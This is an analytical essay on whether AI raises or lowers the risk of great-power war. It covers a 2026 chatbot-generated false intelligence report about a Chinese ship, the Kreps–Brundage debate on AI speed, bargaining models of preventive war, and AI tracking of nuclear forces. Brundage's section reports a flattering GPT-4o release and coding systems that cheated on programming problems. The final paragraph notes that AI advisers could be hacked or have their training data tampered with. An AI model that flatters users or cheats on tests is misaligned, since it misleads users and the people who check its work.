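A recent close call shows how these choices affect how we interpret a single event. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. (Some later accounts date the incident only to "earlier in 2026".) CNN had four anonymous sources. According to a long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

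Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, asking whether a harm would have happened without its supposed cause. The smallest change to this story is that the analyst reads the same manifest without a chatbot. The false report would then probably not have existed, so AI seems to have caused the close call. Defense One (2026) also describes research at the Wharton business school, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Without the chatbot, the analyst might have checked the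 cargo more carefully.

However, an analyst in a hurry could have made the same mistake. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, which makes this difficult to judge. A very similar mistake happened in 1993, long before chatbots, when the United States claimed that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. A world without AI would therefore still have false reports about Chinese ships, though perhaps not this one.

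The answer is less clear for larger changes. If nobody had ever developed AI, the ship might never have sailed, so a historian would have to compare how often such crises happen in each world. If a forecaster's comparison world freezes AI at the end of 2026, the incident happened in both worlds. It then adds nothing to the effect by itself and is useful only as evidence of how often later systems might cause similar errors.

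Preparing for a possible war with China may also have helped make one slightly more likely. In the Slashdot extract, officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it has to fight China one day. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites some intelligence officials as saying that rapid adoption puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster.

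One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but several more things would have had to go wrong. Suppose there was a 50% chance that nobody would catch the error in time, a 10% chance that a boarding would lead to a deadly clash, and a 5% chance that such a clash would grow into a great-power war. The incident then carried a 0.25% risk of great-power war, the same as half a year at an annual hazard of 0.5%. AI errors could therefore matter a good deal if incidents like this were frequent. Eight of them in 20 years would carry a total risk of about 2%.

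Nobody knows how often they get this far. The Indian Express reports that a source told CNN similar AI errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people in the US defence department had used its GenAI.mil platform, and that they had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. One known close call is a very small number for that much use, but most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with Chinese ships, and the military has good reason to keep other close calls secret.

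People can also easily blame AI for human errors. In March 2026, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported on an American missile strike that had killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school. Critics suspected AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note saying that the target was a school. Removing AI would probably not have prevented the strike, but software that reliably matched such notes to target lists might have.

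The ship incident therefore shows that AI can raise the risk of war through false intelligence, but it doesn't show whether AI raises the risk overall. Suppose that without AI, human mistakes would cause ten dangerous false alarms in 20 years. With AI, chatbots cause four new ones but also help analysts catch some of the original ten. The total rises to twelve if they catch two and falls to eight if they catch six. Newspapers could report the same Chinese ship in either case, but they wouldn't report the false alarms that AI had prevented. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the military could give the same manifests to analysts with and without a chatbot and count how many each group gets wrong.

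## Compare with slower AI

Several governments acting together might be able to slow AI down, for example by limiting the largest training runs. The effect on the risk of great-power war would depend on why the transition to powerful AI is dangerous. Slower progress should help if the danger comes from how fast the balance of power changes, but it could make things worse if the danger comes from how long governments must guess what their rivals can do.

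*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND, contains opposing views on how fast to develop AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for moving faster and more openly, while Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger.

### The case for moving faster

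Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and a rival that can't tell whether the weapons are for defence assumes they are for attack and arms too. She thinks AI makes this worse because its progress is much harder to observe than a missile force. Governments are therefore entering what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", in which they all expect powerful AI but none knows how close the others are. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other.

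Her historical parallel is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI, once it exists, to help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many domains. Her argument assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties may come sooner. It also assumes moderate transparency, meaning that the main governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of training runs, while designs and training data can stay secret. She admits that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that hides it, but she thinks rivals could still gradually become more open because they all want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

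The effect of faster progress depends heavily on how far away AGI is. If it is 25 years away, faster progress might spare governments ten years of guessing. If it is three years away, faster progress can spare them two at most, and the same upheaval would then happen within the one remaining year.

It is also unclear whether the arrival of AGI would end the guessing. AGI has no settled definition, so governments might not agree that it had arrived. AI would presumably keep improving afterwards, and each government would still want to know how far ahead or behind its rival was.

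The nuclear parallel has a similar problem. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after the first atomic bombs, when nobody doubted that the technology worked but both sides lacked experience of living with it. Brundage draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries. Those years were dangerous, but the two sides might not have learned any sooner in a faster arms race.

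### The case against speed

Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless someone makes a serious effort to prevent it. He argues that AI is hard to make safe and that being first brings large rewards, so companies and countries will cut corners on safety.

His evidence comes from AI companies. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. In 2025, when he wrote, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. More mature testing could explain part of the change, but we would then expect companies to fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered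 its users, and widely used coding systems cheated on programming problems.

Two of the crises Brundage predicts are wars between states. In a "flash war", automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. In what he calls a preemptive war, a state attacks to stop a rival from gaining AI that the attacker would find intolerable. This report calls that a preventive war. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving states no time to learn slowly as they did during the Cold War.

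There is good evidence of corner-cutting, but only among companies releasing products. A company that ships a flattering chatbot can withdraw it a few days later and lose little. A general who deploys an unreliable warning system risks much more, so might be more careful, or might deploy it anyway because a rival seems about to do the same. Brundage expects competition to make militaries less cautious, but his examples don't show that it has.

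Cutting corners on security could even reduce one cause of war. Brundage reports that the leading companies are years away from being able to stop a capable state from stealing their models. If China could copy an American model soon after it was finished, it would have less reason to fear falling far behind. But the theft might itself cause a crisis, and it would spread dangerous systems to more reckless users.

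### Separate speed from openness

Kreps and Brundage seem to disagree about speed, but each also varies something besides speed. Kreps wants progress that is fast and transparent. Brundage objects to unbridled competition and proposes common safety standards, with ways to verify compliance and incentives to comply. Standards like these might slow AI progress, but they could also reduce the danger without slowing progress much.

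Suppose the 20-year risk of great-power war is as follows (all numbers invented):

| | Little transparency | Moderate transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Slower AI | 12% | 7% |
| Faster AI | 14% | 9% |

In this example, speed raises the risk by 2 percentage points whether progress is transparent or secretive. Comparing fast, transparent progress with slow, secretive progress makes speed look safer, because openness lowers the risk by 5 points and the total falls from 12% to 9%. Comparing fast, secretive progress with slow, transparent progress overstates the danger of speed, which accounts for only 2 of the 7 points between them.

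With the true numbers, faster AI might look better in both columns. A defender of faster AI would have to hold transparency fixed to show this, which may be unrealistic if speed affects transparency. A government that learns about its rival's models six months late will be further out of date when progress is fast. Companies in a close race also have more reason to hide their best ideas. On the other hand, larger training runs need larger data centres, which are easier to see. The editors of the collection suggest that the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely, and neither side offers evidence that settles this.

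In the same collection, Fearon finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising because they make panicked responses and harmful uses of AI more likely. He doesn't develop the point because his argument, that AGI will not free states from the threat of nuclear retaliation, doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Why sudden shifts of power are dangerous

The bargaining model explains more precisely why speed matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a large, rapid shift of power can underlie all three of the following: preventive wars, wars caused by first-strike advantages and wars over strategic territory.

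As in the earlier example of preventive war, state A is rising, state B is declining, and they are dividing a good that yields 1 every year. Both value next year's yield at δ times this year's, where δ is the discount factor, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). B would win a war with probability p_t this year and p_(t+1) next year, and it would lose c from the fighting itself.

If B attacks now, it can expect p_t/(1 − δ) − c. If it waits, it gets at most the whole good this year, worth 1. From next year on, A will concede only enough to keep B from attacking, which is what war would then be worth to B. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[p_(t+1)/(1 − δ) − c]. B attacks if war now is worth more than that, and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

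p_t − δp_(t+1) > (1 − δ)[1 + (1 − δ)c].

The left side grows as B's future chances get worse. The right side reflects the most A can hand over this year and the benefit of delaying the losses from war.

Suppose δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p_t = 0.6. War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to B. If B's chance of winning will fall to 0.50 next year, a war then would be worth 4, or 3.6 today. A would have to give B 1.4 this year to prevent an attack, but the good yields only 1 a year, so B attacks. If B's chance will fall only to 0.57, A needs to give it 0.77 this year, which A can do, so there is no war. B attacks if its chance will fall below about 0.544, a drop of about 5.6 percentage points in a year.

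If the same fall from 0.60 to 0.50 takes four years, with no more than 3 points lost in any year, B never attacks, because each year A can compensate B for the next small loss. This is the best theoretical argument for slower AI.

The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- Both states know how the balance will change and care only about their average payoff.
- A war settles the dispute for good.
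- A will give up everything this year to avoid war, but can't promise to be generous later.
- War is cheap, costing B only a tenth of the value of the whole stream.

The result depends heavily on how much A is assumed to concede later. Peace saves both states the cost of a war, and the formula assumes that A keeps all of that saving from next year on. Suppose instead that war would also cost A 1, and that A later concedes everything it could not secure by fighting. Powell's more general condition then applies, and B attacks only if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.34, so a fall to 0.50 no longer causes a war. Even an incomplete agreement to share the gains from AI could therefore make a fast transition much safer.

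B's decision also depends on c, the cost of war. If c is more than 5, attacking is worth less than 1 to B, so B would rather take this year's concession, however bad its prospects are. In a nuclear war, c would surely be more than 5 for most disputed goods. A state might still attack if it expected a limited war, or if it thought that by waiting it would lose its independence and not just some territory.

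Patience, by contrast, makes the declining state more likely to attack. With δ = 0.99, B attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.4 points, because one year's concession is only a hundredth of what is at stake, too little to make up for a lasting loss. The line between 0.50 and 0.57 is therefore only an illustration, and 5 points a year is not a general limit on how fast AI can safely shift the odds of winning.

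Krainin (2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts of power can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Suppose δ is 0.99, so the whole stream is worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. B's chance of winning falls by 2 points a year for twenty years, from 0.6 to 0.2. Attacking now is worth 50 to B. Waiting would be worth only about 43, even if B received the whole good for twenty years and then everything that A could not secure by fighting. B therefore attacks, although it would not attack over a single 2-point fall if A were equally generous. Slowing AI may not be enough to prevent war if one side still expects to end up far weaker.

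Uncertainty about whether A's AI programme will succeed connects this model to the worry that Kreps raises. Suppose again that δ = 0.9 and c = 1, and that the programme has an 80% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of cutting B's chance of winning to 0.2. B's average chance of winning is then 0.52, which is low enough for B to attack. In 80% of cases, B would be going to war over a programme that was going to fail. Better information would prevent those wars, but it would not stop B from attacking a programme that was succeeding.

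### What a slowdown does to the shift

A slowdown makes preventive war less likely only if it reduces the yearly shift of power between rivals. Suppose state A is one year ahead of state B and both halve their pace. A is still a year ahead, but a year now brings half as much progress, so its military advantage should be smaller. If only A slows down, B catches up. That lowers the risk at first, but if B then overtakes A, A becomes the declining state and has its own reason to attack.

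The gains from slowing down may also be uneven. In the example with the dividing line between 5 and 6 points, slowing the yearly shift from 15 points to 8 doesn't prevent war, but slowing it from 8 to 4 does. At 4 points the motive for preventive war is already gone, so slowing the shift further to 2 can only help in other ways, such as preventing accidents or giving governments time to talk. Nobody knows where the real line is, so each reduction probably lowers the risk a little.

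*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers commitment problems a bigger danger than private information in the period before one state develops superintelligence. If that is right, the argument from power shifts should count for more than the one from ambiguity, and slower progress looks better. But this ranking is a judgement, and a short period of very poor information could still be worse than a long period of gradual decline.

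### Pace against duration

Slower AI could make each year safer and still raise the total risk of war, because it makes the dangerous period longer. Suppose a fast transition to AGI takes 3 years, with a 3% risk of war each year, and a slow one takes 12 years, with a 1% risk each year. The total risk is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%, for the fast transition and 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%, for the slow one.

Both paths should be compared up to the same end date, after both transitions have finished. The first number covers 3 years and the second covers 12, so the comparison leaves out the risk that people on the fast path face in the other nine years. Comparing only the first 3 years would be just as misleading, but in favor of the slow path, whose risk would then be only 3%.

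The table adds the years after the transition.

| Annual hazard after the transition | Fast path, 12 years | Slow path, 12 years | Fast path, 30 years | Slow path, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on both paths | 9.6% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5% on both paths | 12.8% | 11.4% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| 0.5% after the fast transition, 0.1% after the slow one | 12.8% | 11.4% | 20.3% | 12.9% |

If the later hazard is the same on both paths, the fast path is safer only when that hazard is below about 0.32% a year. The fast path replaces nine years of the slow transition with nine years in the world that follows. Extending the horizon beyond 12 years doesn't change the break-even point, because both paths have the same yearly hazard from then on.

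Someone who expects AGI to bring a stable peace should therefore be more willing to hurry than someone who expects the world after AGI to be about as dangerous as the present, because they have much more to gain from reaching it early.

The third row may be the most important. A rushed transition could leave behind poorly tested weapons and no working agreements, while a slow one might give governments time to build institutions that last. In that case, pace would affect the risk long after the transition. A slow transition could also raise the later risk, for example if it left two heavily armed blocs where a fast one would have left a single dominant power. Kreps and Brundage don't estimate the yearly risk during or after the transition, so we can't use their arguments to determine which row is closest to the truth.

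A long race also costs money, and Powell shows that this expense can cause war even without a sudden shift of power. In his model, two very patient states must spend part of their resources on defence every year. If they spend 12% of their combined resources on deterring each other, but a war would destroy only 10%, at least one of them prefers to fight once and end that spending.

In 1953 President Eisenhower similarly worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war", and that the United States might have to consider attacking first. The United States kept paying for deterrence, and the two countries did not go to war. A nuclear war would do far more damage than even a very expensive arms race, so the cost of an arms race is most likely to lead to war if a government believes it can win with little damage to itself. An AI slowdown would avoid this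 problem if it also limited military spending, but might not if both sides kept building data centres and missiles.

### A lasting slowdown or a temporary pause

A lasting slowdown keeps each year's change in AI smaller, but a temporary pause can have the opposite effect. During a pause, visible progress stops, but chips can still get faster and researchers can still have ideas, so AI may advance unusually quickly once the pause ends.

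Suppose uninterrupted AI progress would lower B's 60% chance of winning by 3 points a year. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, B never attacks. Now suppose both states pause AI progress for two years, then make up all the missed progress in the first year afterwards, on top of that year's usual progress. B's chance would fall by 9 points in that year, from 60% to 51%. B foresees this and attacks in the last year of the pause. Even if the states made up only half of the missed progress, the fall would be 6 points, which is still just enough to cause a war. A lasting slowdown to 1.5 points a year would not cause one.

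Secret work during a pause could produce the same kind of jump. A state that discovered a rival's secret work might face an immediate and permanent disadvantage, and even suspecting a rival of cheating could lead it to act. Without a pause, the same research would probably attract less suspicion.

It is hard to find a policy that would slow AI for long. A limit on chips may work only until researchers learn to do more with fewer of them, and a treaty may collapse when a new government takes office. If a policy meant to last fails after two years, it has produced only a pause. A government should therefore estimate how long its slowdown would hold, and what would happen to AI afterwards, before claiming the benefits of the slower world.

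A pause can still help if governments use the time well. Brundage notes that nuclear hotlines came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how easily the two sides could miscalculate, and that past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research. A six-month pause might be long enough to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but hardly long enough to design and test a system of inspections. A pause would be most useful shortly before a dangerous step, when governments know what they need to agree on but have run out of time.

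Better defences can also make the shift of power less sudden, without slowing AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In the example, B would no longer attack if such defences reduced its expected loss in a single year from 10 points to 5. But A might not be able to tell whether B's new weapons were only for defence, and could respond by building more of its own.

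## Work out what better intelligence does

Two governments that misjudge each other's strength or resolve can end up in a war that both would have avoided with better information. Helping them judge more accurately is one of the main ways AI could lower the risk of great-power war. How much this helps depends on how accurate the AI is and which governments have it.

### From better estimates to peace

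The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Such a disagreement can rule out every deal, as in the earlier example of private information.

Two sides can avoid a fight without fully agreeing on their chances of winning. Fearon imagines two players who can either divide $100 peacefully or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If one puts its chance of winning at 80% and the other puts its own at 70%, they demand at least $60 and $50, which is $10 more than there is to divide. If better intelligence lowers both estimates by 10 points, they demand at least $50 and $40, and a deal is possible again. Their estimates still add up to 130%, but in this example deals exist as long as the total is below 140%, because fighting would cost the two players a combined $40 of the $100.

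The more destructive a war would be, the more two governments can disagree about who would win without either choosing to fight. An all-out war between two nuclear powers would be so destructive that optimism about winning is unlikely to cause one by itself. Better estimates of strength probably matter more for limited wars, which a government might expect to win with bearable losses.

When two governments disagree about who would win, AI could uncover some of the secrets behind the disagreement and correct faulty analysis. It would do less about emotion, which Blainey thought was often the real source of optimism.

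Resolve is harder to estimate than strength, and imperfect information about it can make war more likely. In the earlier example, A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.35, so it must choose between a small demand that B always accepts and a large one that leads to war if B's costs are low. With these numbers, A makes the large demand if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B's costs are high.

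Now suppose A uses an AI system to estimate whether B's costs are high or low, and the system is equally accurate in both cases. The table shows the chance of war for two invented starting points.

| Accuracy of the AI | Chance of war if B's costs are high in 50% of cases | Chance of war if B's costs are high in 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 0% |
| 65% | 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 10% | 15% |
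| 95% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, A gambles from the start. An accuracy of 65% changes nothing, because even when the AI reports low costs, there is still a 35% chance that they are high, which is enough for A to gamble. Once accuracy passes 67%, A backs down whenever the AI reports low costs, and the chance of war falls sharply.

In the last column, A is cautious without AI and never provokes a war. With AI, A makes the large demand when the system reports high costs. The report is sometimes wrong, so war becomes possible. A takes this risk because it gains on average. The risk disappears only when the AI is perfect.

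Deciding which column is closer to relations between the United States and China takes judgement. Decades without a war between them suggest that both mostly avoid demands that the other would fight over. If so, moderately good intelligence about resolve could do more harm than good, even though excellent intelligence would do little harm.

Everyone in this table agrees about who would win. Fey and Ramsay show more generally that mutual optimism is never necessary for war and sometimes isn't sufficient. They also find wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about winning. An AI system that corrected governments' overconfidence would therefore prevent some wars but not all.

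Better intelligence can also make surprise attacks harder. In the earlier example of first-strike advantage, A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, so peace holds only if the split gives A between 0.6 and 0.65. If both sides can see an attack coming, they gain less by striking first. If A's probabilities become 0.63 and 0.58, for example, the range widens to between 0.53 and 0.73. Each side also has less reason to attack out of fear that the other is about to.

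### Evidence from spy satellites

The nearest real-world test of this argument is a study of reconnaissance satellites that the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2021 and summarised for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. They compared which states had such satellites between 1950 and 2010 with data on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. States with satellites were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute, even after Early and Gartzke allowed for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

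The result supports the argument about surprise attack, but states did not acquire satellites at random. Rich, well-armed states got them first, and the first three (the United States, the Soviet Union and China) all had nuclear weapons. If rich states come under attack in 1% of years and poor ones in 3%, and only rich states have satellites, then satellites will appear to prevent two-thirds of attacks even if they do nothing. Researchers can adjust for wealth and power, but adjusting for caution is harder. A government careful enough to invest in early warning may also be careful not to provoke its neighbours.

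Selection can also hide a benefit. A state that expects an attack has more reason to buy a satellite, which would make satellites look less protective than they are. In January 2022, SpaceX launched a Ukrainian reconnaissance satellite while Russian troops were gathering at the border, as Early and Gartzke mention in an article for Good Authority, a political science website.

Their public summaries give the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't derive a risk multiplier from them. Even a precise figure for satellites would not carry over directly to great-power war, because the evidence comes almost entirely from smaller conflicts. By most counts, there were no great-power wars between 1954 and 2010.

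Early and Gartzke argue that satellites are calming because they spy in the open, a feature AI may also lack. A government that knows about a satellite still can't easily hide a tank division from it, so each side knows what the other can see and can bargain on that basis. Most other spying works only while it is secret. If a spy finds a gap in the enemy's defences, the spy's government is tempted to attack before the enemy closes it.

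Using AI to count ships in commercial satellite images is close to the first kind of spying. Using it to find a flaw in a rival's air-defence software is the second kind, and could encourage an attack. An estimate of AI's effect should therefore treat these uses separately.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a hard test for the satellite argument. Shortly before it, Early and Gartzke wrote that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a large invasion, and that the size of the force it would need might make Putin hesitate. They added that satellites can show what an army is doing but not why. Russia built up its forces openly and used the build-up to make demands, and many observers suspected a bluff.

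After the invasion, Early and Gartzke replied in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as people commit crimes in front of cameras. That is fair, since one war can't refute a claim about probabilities. They also pointed out that satellite images helped Ukrainian units find and destroy Russian armoured columns. A future attacker who takes this into account should expect a harder war. Still, the case shows that clear images of an enemy's tanks may reveal little about its leader's plans.

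### What AI can predict

AI might do better than satellites at this by predicting what a rival will do. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language models on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test, did better than the general public but worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

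Matching superforecasters on such a test would not show that a model can predict a great-power war. These tests need many questions with public answers that arrive within weeks or months. Great-power wars are too rare to supply many, so a model could be badly wrong about them with little effect on its score.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true risk of war next year is 0.5%, a model that forecasts 5% overstates the risk tenfold. But this worsens its expected score on the question by only about 0.002, which nobody would notice on a test with hundreds of other questions.

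Even an accurate warning system can also raise more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a rival prepares an attack in one month out of every thousand, and an AI system detects 90% of these preparations and raises a false alarm in only 1% of other months. Over 10,000 months it would raise about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones. Mobilising after every alarm would create about a hundred unnecessary crises, but a government that learned to ignore the alarms could miss a real attack. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 showed how far such an error can get before anyone catches it.

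Attacks are also hard to predict because a leader may tell only a few people about the plan, or may not have decided yet. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if the governments in a crisis can't tell whether it will end in war, outside researchers can't either unless they are better informed. An intelligence agency's AI might be better informed, because it could combine its own government's secrets with secrets stolen from the rival. A public forecasting test can't measure this advantage, so it may understate what governments can do with AI.

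A correct forecast only helps if leaders act on it. A president who wants a war can ignore a warning that it will go badly, or have analysts rerun the model with different assumptions until it predicts victory. AI could make this easier, since the result would still look objective. Two rivals might also train separate models on their own secret data and each trust only the model that favours its own side, so AI would reinforce their disagreement about who would win.

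Outsiders can limit some of this. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, argue that private owners of imaging satellites give the public another source of information and can reveal what governments once kept secret. For instance, in 2014 a project at the American Association for the Advancement of Science used commercial images to analyse activity around Russian bases, and the images contradicted the Kremlin's denials of involvement in Crimea. But outsiders can't check a forecast based on intercepted phone calls that only the government has heard.

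### New secrets

A rival can also respond to better intelligence by creating new secrets. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with no private information, invest in their armies and then bargain. They show that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

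Suppose, for example, that A can buy an expensive weapon and B can't see whether it has done so. If B were certain that A had the weapon, it would make a concession to avoid war. A could then save the money and still get the concession. If B were certain that A didn't have the weapon, it would concede nothing, and A might gain by buying one secretly. So B can't stay certain either way. Sometimes B will refuse to concede because it wrongly thinks A is bluffing, and the two will go to war.

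AI-based sensors that could spot the weapon would remove this uncertainty. A might then invest in something the sensors can't detect, such as better software or convincing decoys. Wilson (2021) makes a similar point about nuclear forces. More transparency could discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons, but it could also push states to hide or protect their forces in new ways and leave everyone less certain.

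New secrets need not cancel the whole benefit of better intelligence, because hiding things costs money and some things are too big to hide. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia could conceal its intentions but not its tanks. The objection is therefore strongest for software, including AI itself, and weakest for large conventional forces. A researcher who expects AI to remove half of the dangerous disagreement between two rivals might lower that estimate to a quarter to allow for their adapting, but has no good reason to lower it to zero.

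Uncertainty may also keep the peace. *When Does War Transpire?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises work by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who conclude that states dislike unknown odds and avoid wars with uncertain outcomes. For example, suppose A's chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and each side plans for the worst. A assumes its chance is 0.4, and B assumes its own is 0.3. If each side would also lose 0.1 by fighting, both prefer peace at any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.8.

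If AI then shows that A's chance is exactly 0.6, the range shrinks to 0.5–0.7. Deals still exist, so certainty doesn't cause a war by itself. But if the existing split gives A 0.4, which was safe before, A will now demand more or fight. Better information therefore helps overconfident governments keep the peace but can remove a useful restraint on cautious ones.

### Intelligence for one side only

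The effect of better intelligence depends on whether the rival has the same information, as well as on how accurate it is. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) describes a game in which two players each search one of two places for treasure and split it if both find it. Without help, each can expect half the treasure. If an AI gives the location to only one player, that player can expect three-quarters, but if it gives the location to both, each can again expect half.

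In this game one player's gain is always the other's loss, so information can't hurt both. But war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so a secret advantage can make both worse off, including the side that has it.

Suppose A holds 0.6 of a disputed good, B holds the other 0.4, and they have no time to renegotiate. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.4, both equally likely, and neither side knows which. The average is 0.6, so war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both prefer to keep what they have.

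A is now about to switch on an AI system that will show only A its true chance of winning, and B knows about the system. If the chance is 0.8, war is worth 0.7 to A, so A will attack and B can expect only 0.1. If the chance is 0.4, A will keep the peace and B will keep its 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.25 to B on average, and attacking now is worth 0.3, so B attacks before the system is ready. Both sides can then expect 0.1 less than if nobody had built it.

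A could try to prevent this by promising not to use the system, but B would have no way to check. Sharing the results would work better, provided the two had time to agree on a new split. If A's chance of winning turned out to be 0.8, both would prefer any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. If it turned out to be 0.4, the range would be 0.3 to 0.5.

States share intelligence more readily when sharing it doesn't destroy its value. The United States could warn the world about Russia's build-up in 2022 because Russia couldn't stop satellites from seeing it, even knowing they were there. The United States would be much less willing to explain how it had broken a Russian code. AI that finds such secrets is therefore more likely to give only one side an advantage than AI that analyses images anyone can buy.

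### Finding nuclear weapons

One-sided intelligence is most dangerous when it threatens a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Better intelligence about where missile submarines and mobile launchers are could undermine deterrence even if it made every estimate of strength more accurate.

Geist and Lohn considered this problem in a 2018 RAND report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* They drew on three workshops in May and June 2017, where nuclear-security experts, AI researchers and officials discussed the years up to 2040. Participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability, but not on how or why.

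At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a specialist in neural networks that generate convincing fakes, disagreed, arguing that states could protect their launchers by fooling the systems that look for them. Participants in the third workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications networks instead. That might work, but blinding a nuclear rival's sensors during a crisis could look like the start of a war.

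Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it doesn't work, as long as the rival believes it does, and that a "nearly effective" capability might be even more dangerous than one that already works. The last few percentage points of accuracy can make a large difference. For example, suppose B has 100 mobile missiles, and A's system gives A the same independent chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack.

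| Chance of destroying each missile | Expected number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

At 90%, A would face near-certain retaliation, so B is still fairly safe. At 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile survives, but A may overrate its system and attack anyway. B may also expect A's system to reach 99.9% soon. In a crisis, B might then let local commanders launch without orders from the capital, or use its missiles before it loses them. By 99.9%, B may have given up on resisting A by threatening nuclear retaliation.

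The danger could therefore rise as AI improves and then fall again, like the risk in the last column of the earlier table. But it's unclear whether a working capability would be safer. Even at 99.9%, at least one missile has a 10% chance of surviving, and a reckless leader might accept that risk. B could also foresee being disarmed and attack long before then.

B's response could also keep A's system from becoming fully effective. At 99% accuracy, doubling B's missiles from 100 to 200 cuts the chance that none survives from 37% to 13%. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) suggested that North Korea might react to better tracking by building more launchers, and Russia by turning to weapons that are harder to detect. Russia had already revealed one such weapon in 2015, the Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone with a huge nuclear warhead. Geist and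 Lohn saw it as a response to American missile defences and America's ability to target Russian nuclear forces. If each improvement in tracking leads to more or better-hidden weapons, A's system could remain nearly effective for decades.

The result also depends on the assumption that each weapon's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. A decoy that fools the system once may fool it every time, so many missiles could survive together. A breakthrough in undersea sensing could instead expose a whole fleet at once.

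Geist and Lohn also describe how AI could make nuclear crises safer. A proven AI adviser with no direct connection to the weapons could help leaders avoid human errors and make miscalculation less likely by increasing transparency. But many of the experts worried that an enemy could hack the adviser, tamper with its training data or feed it false inputs. A leader who had learned to trust the adviser might be slow to notice such interference.

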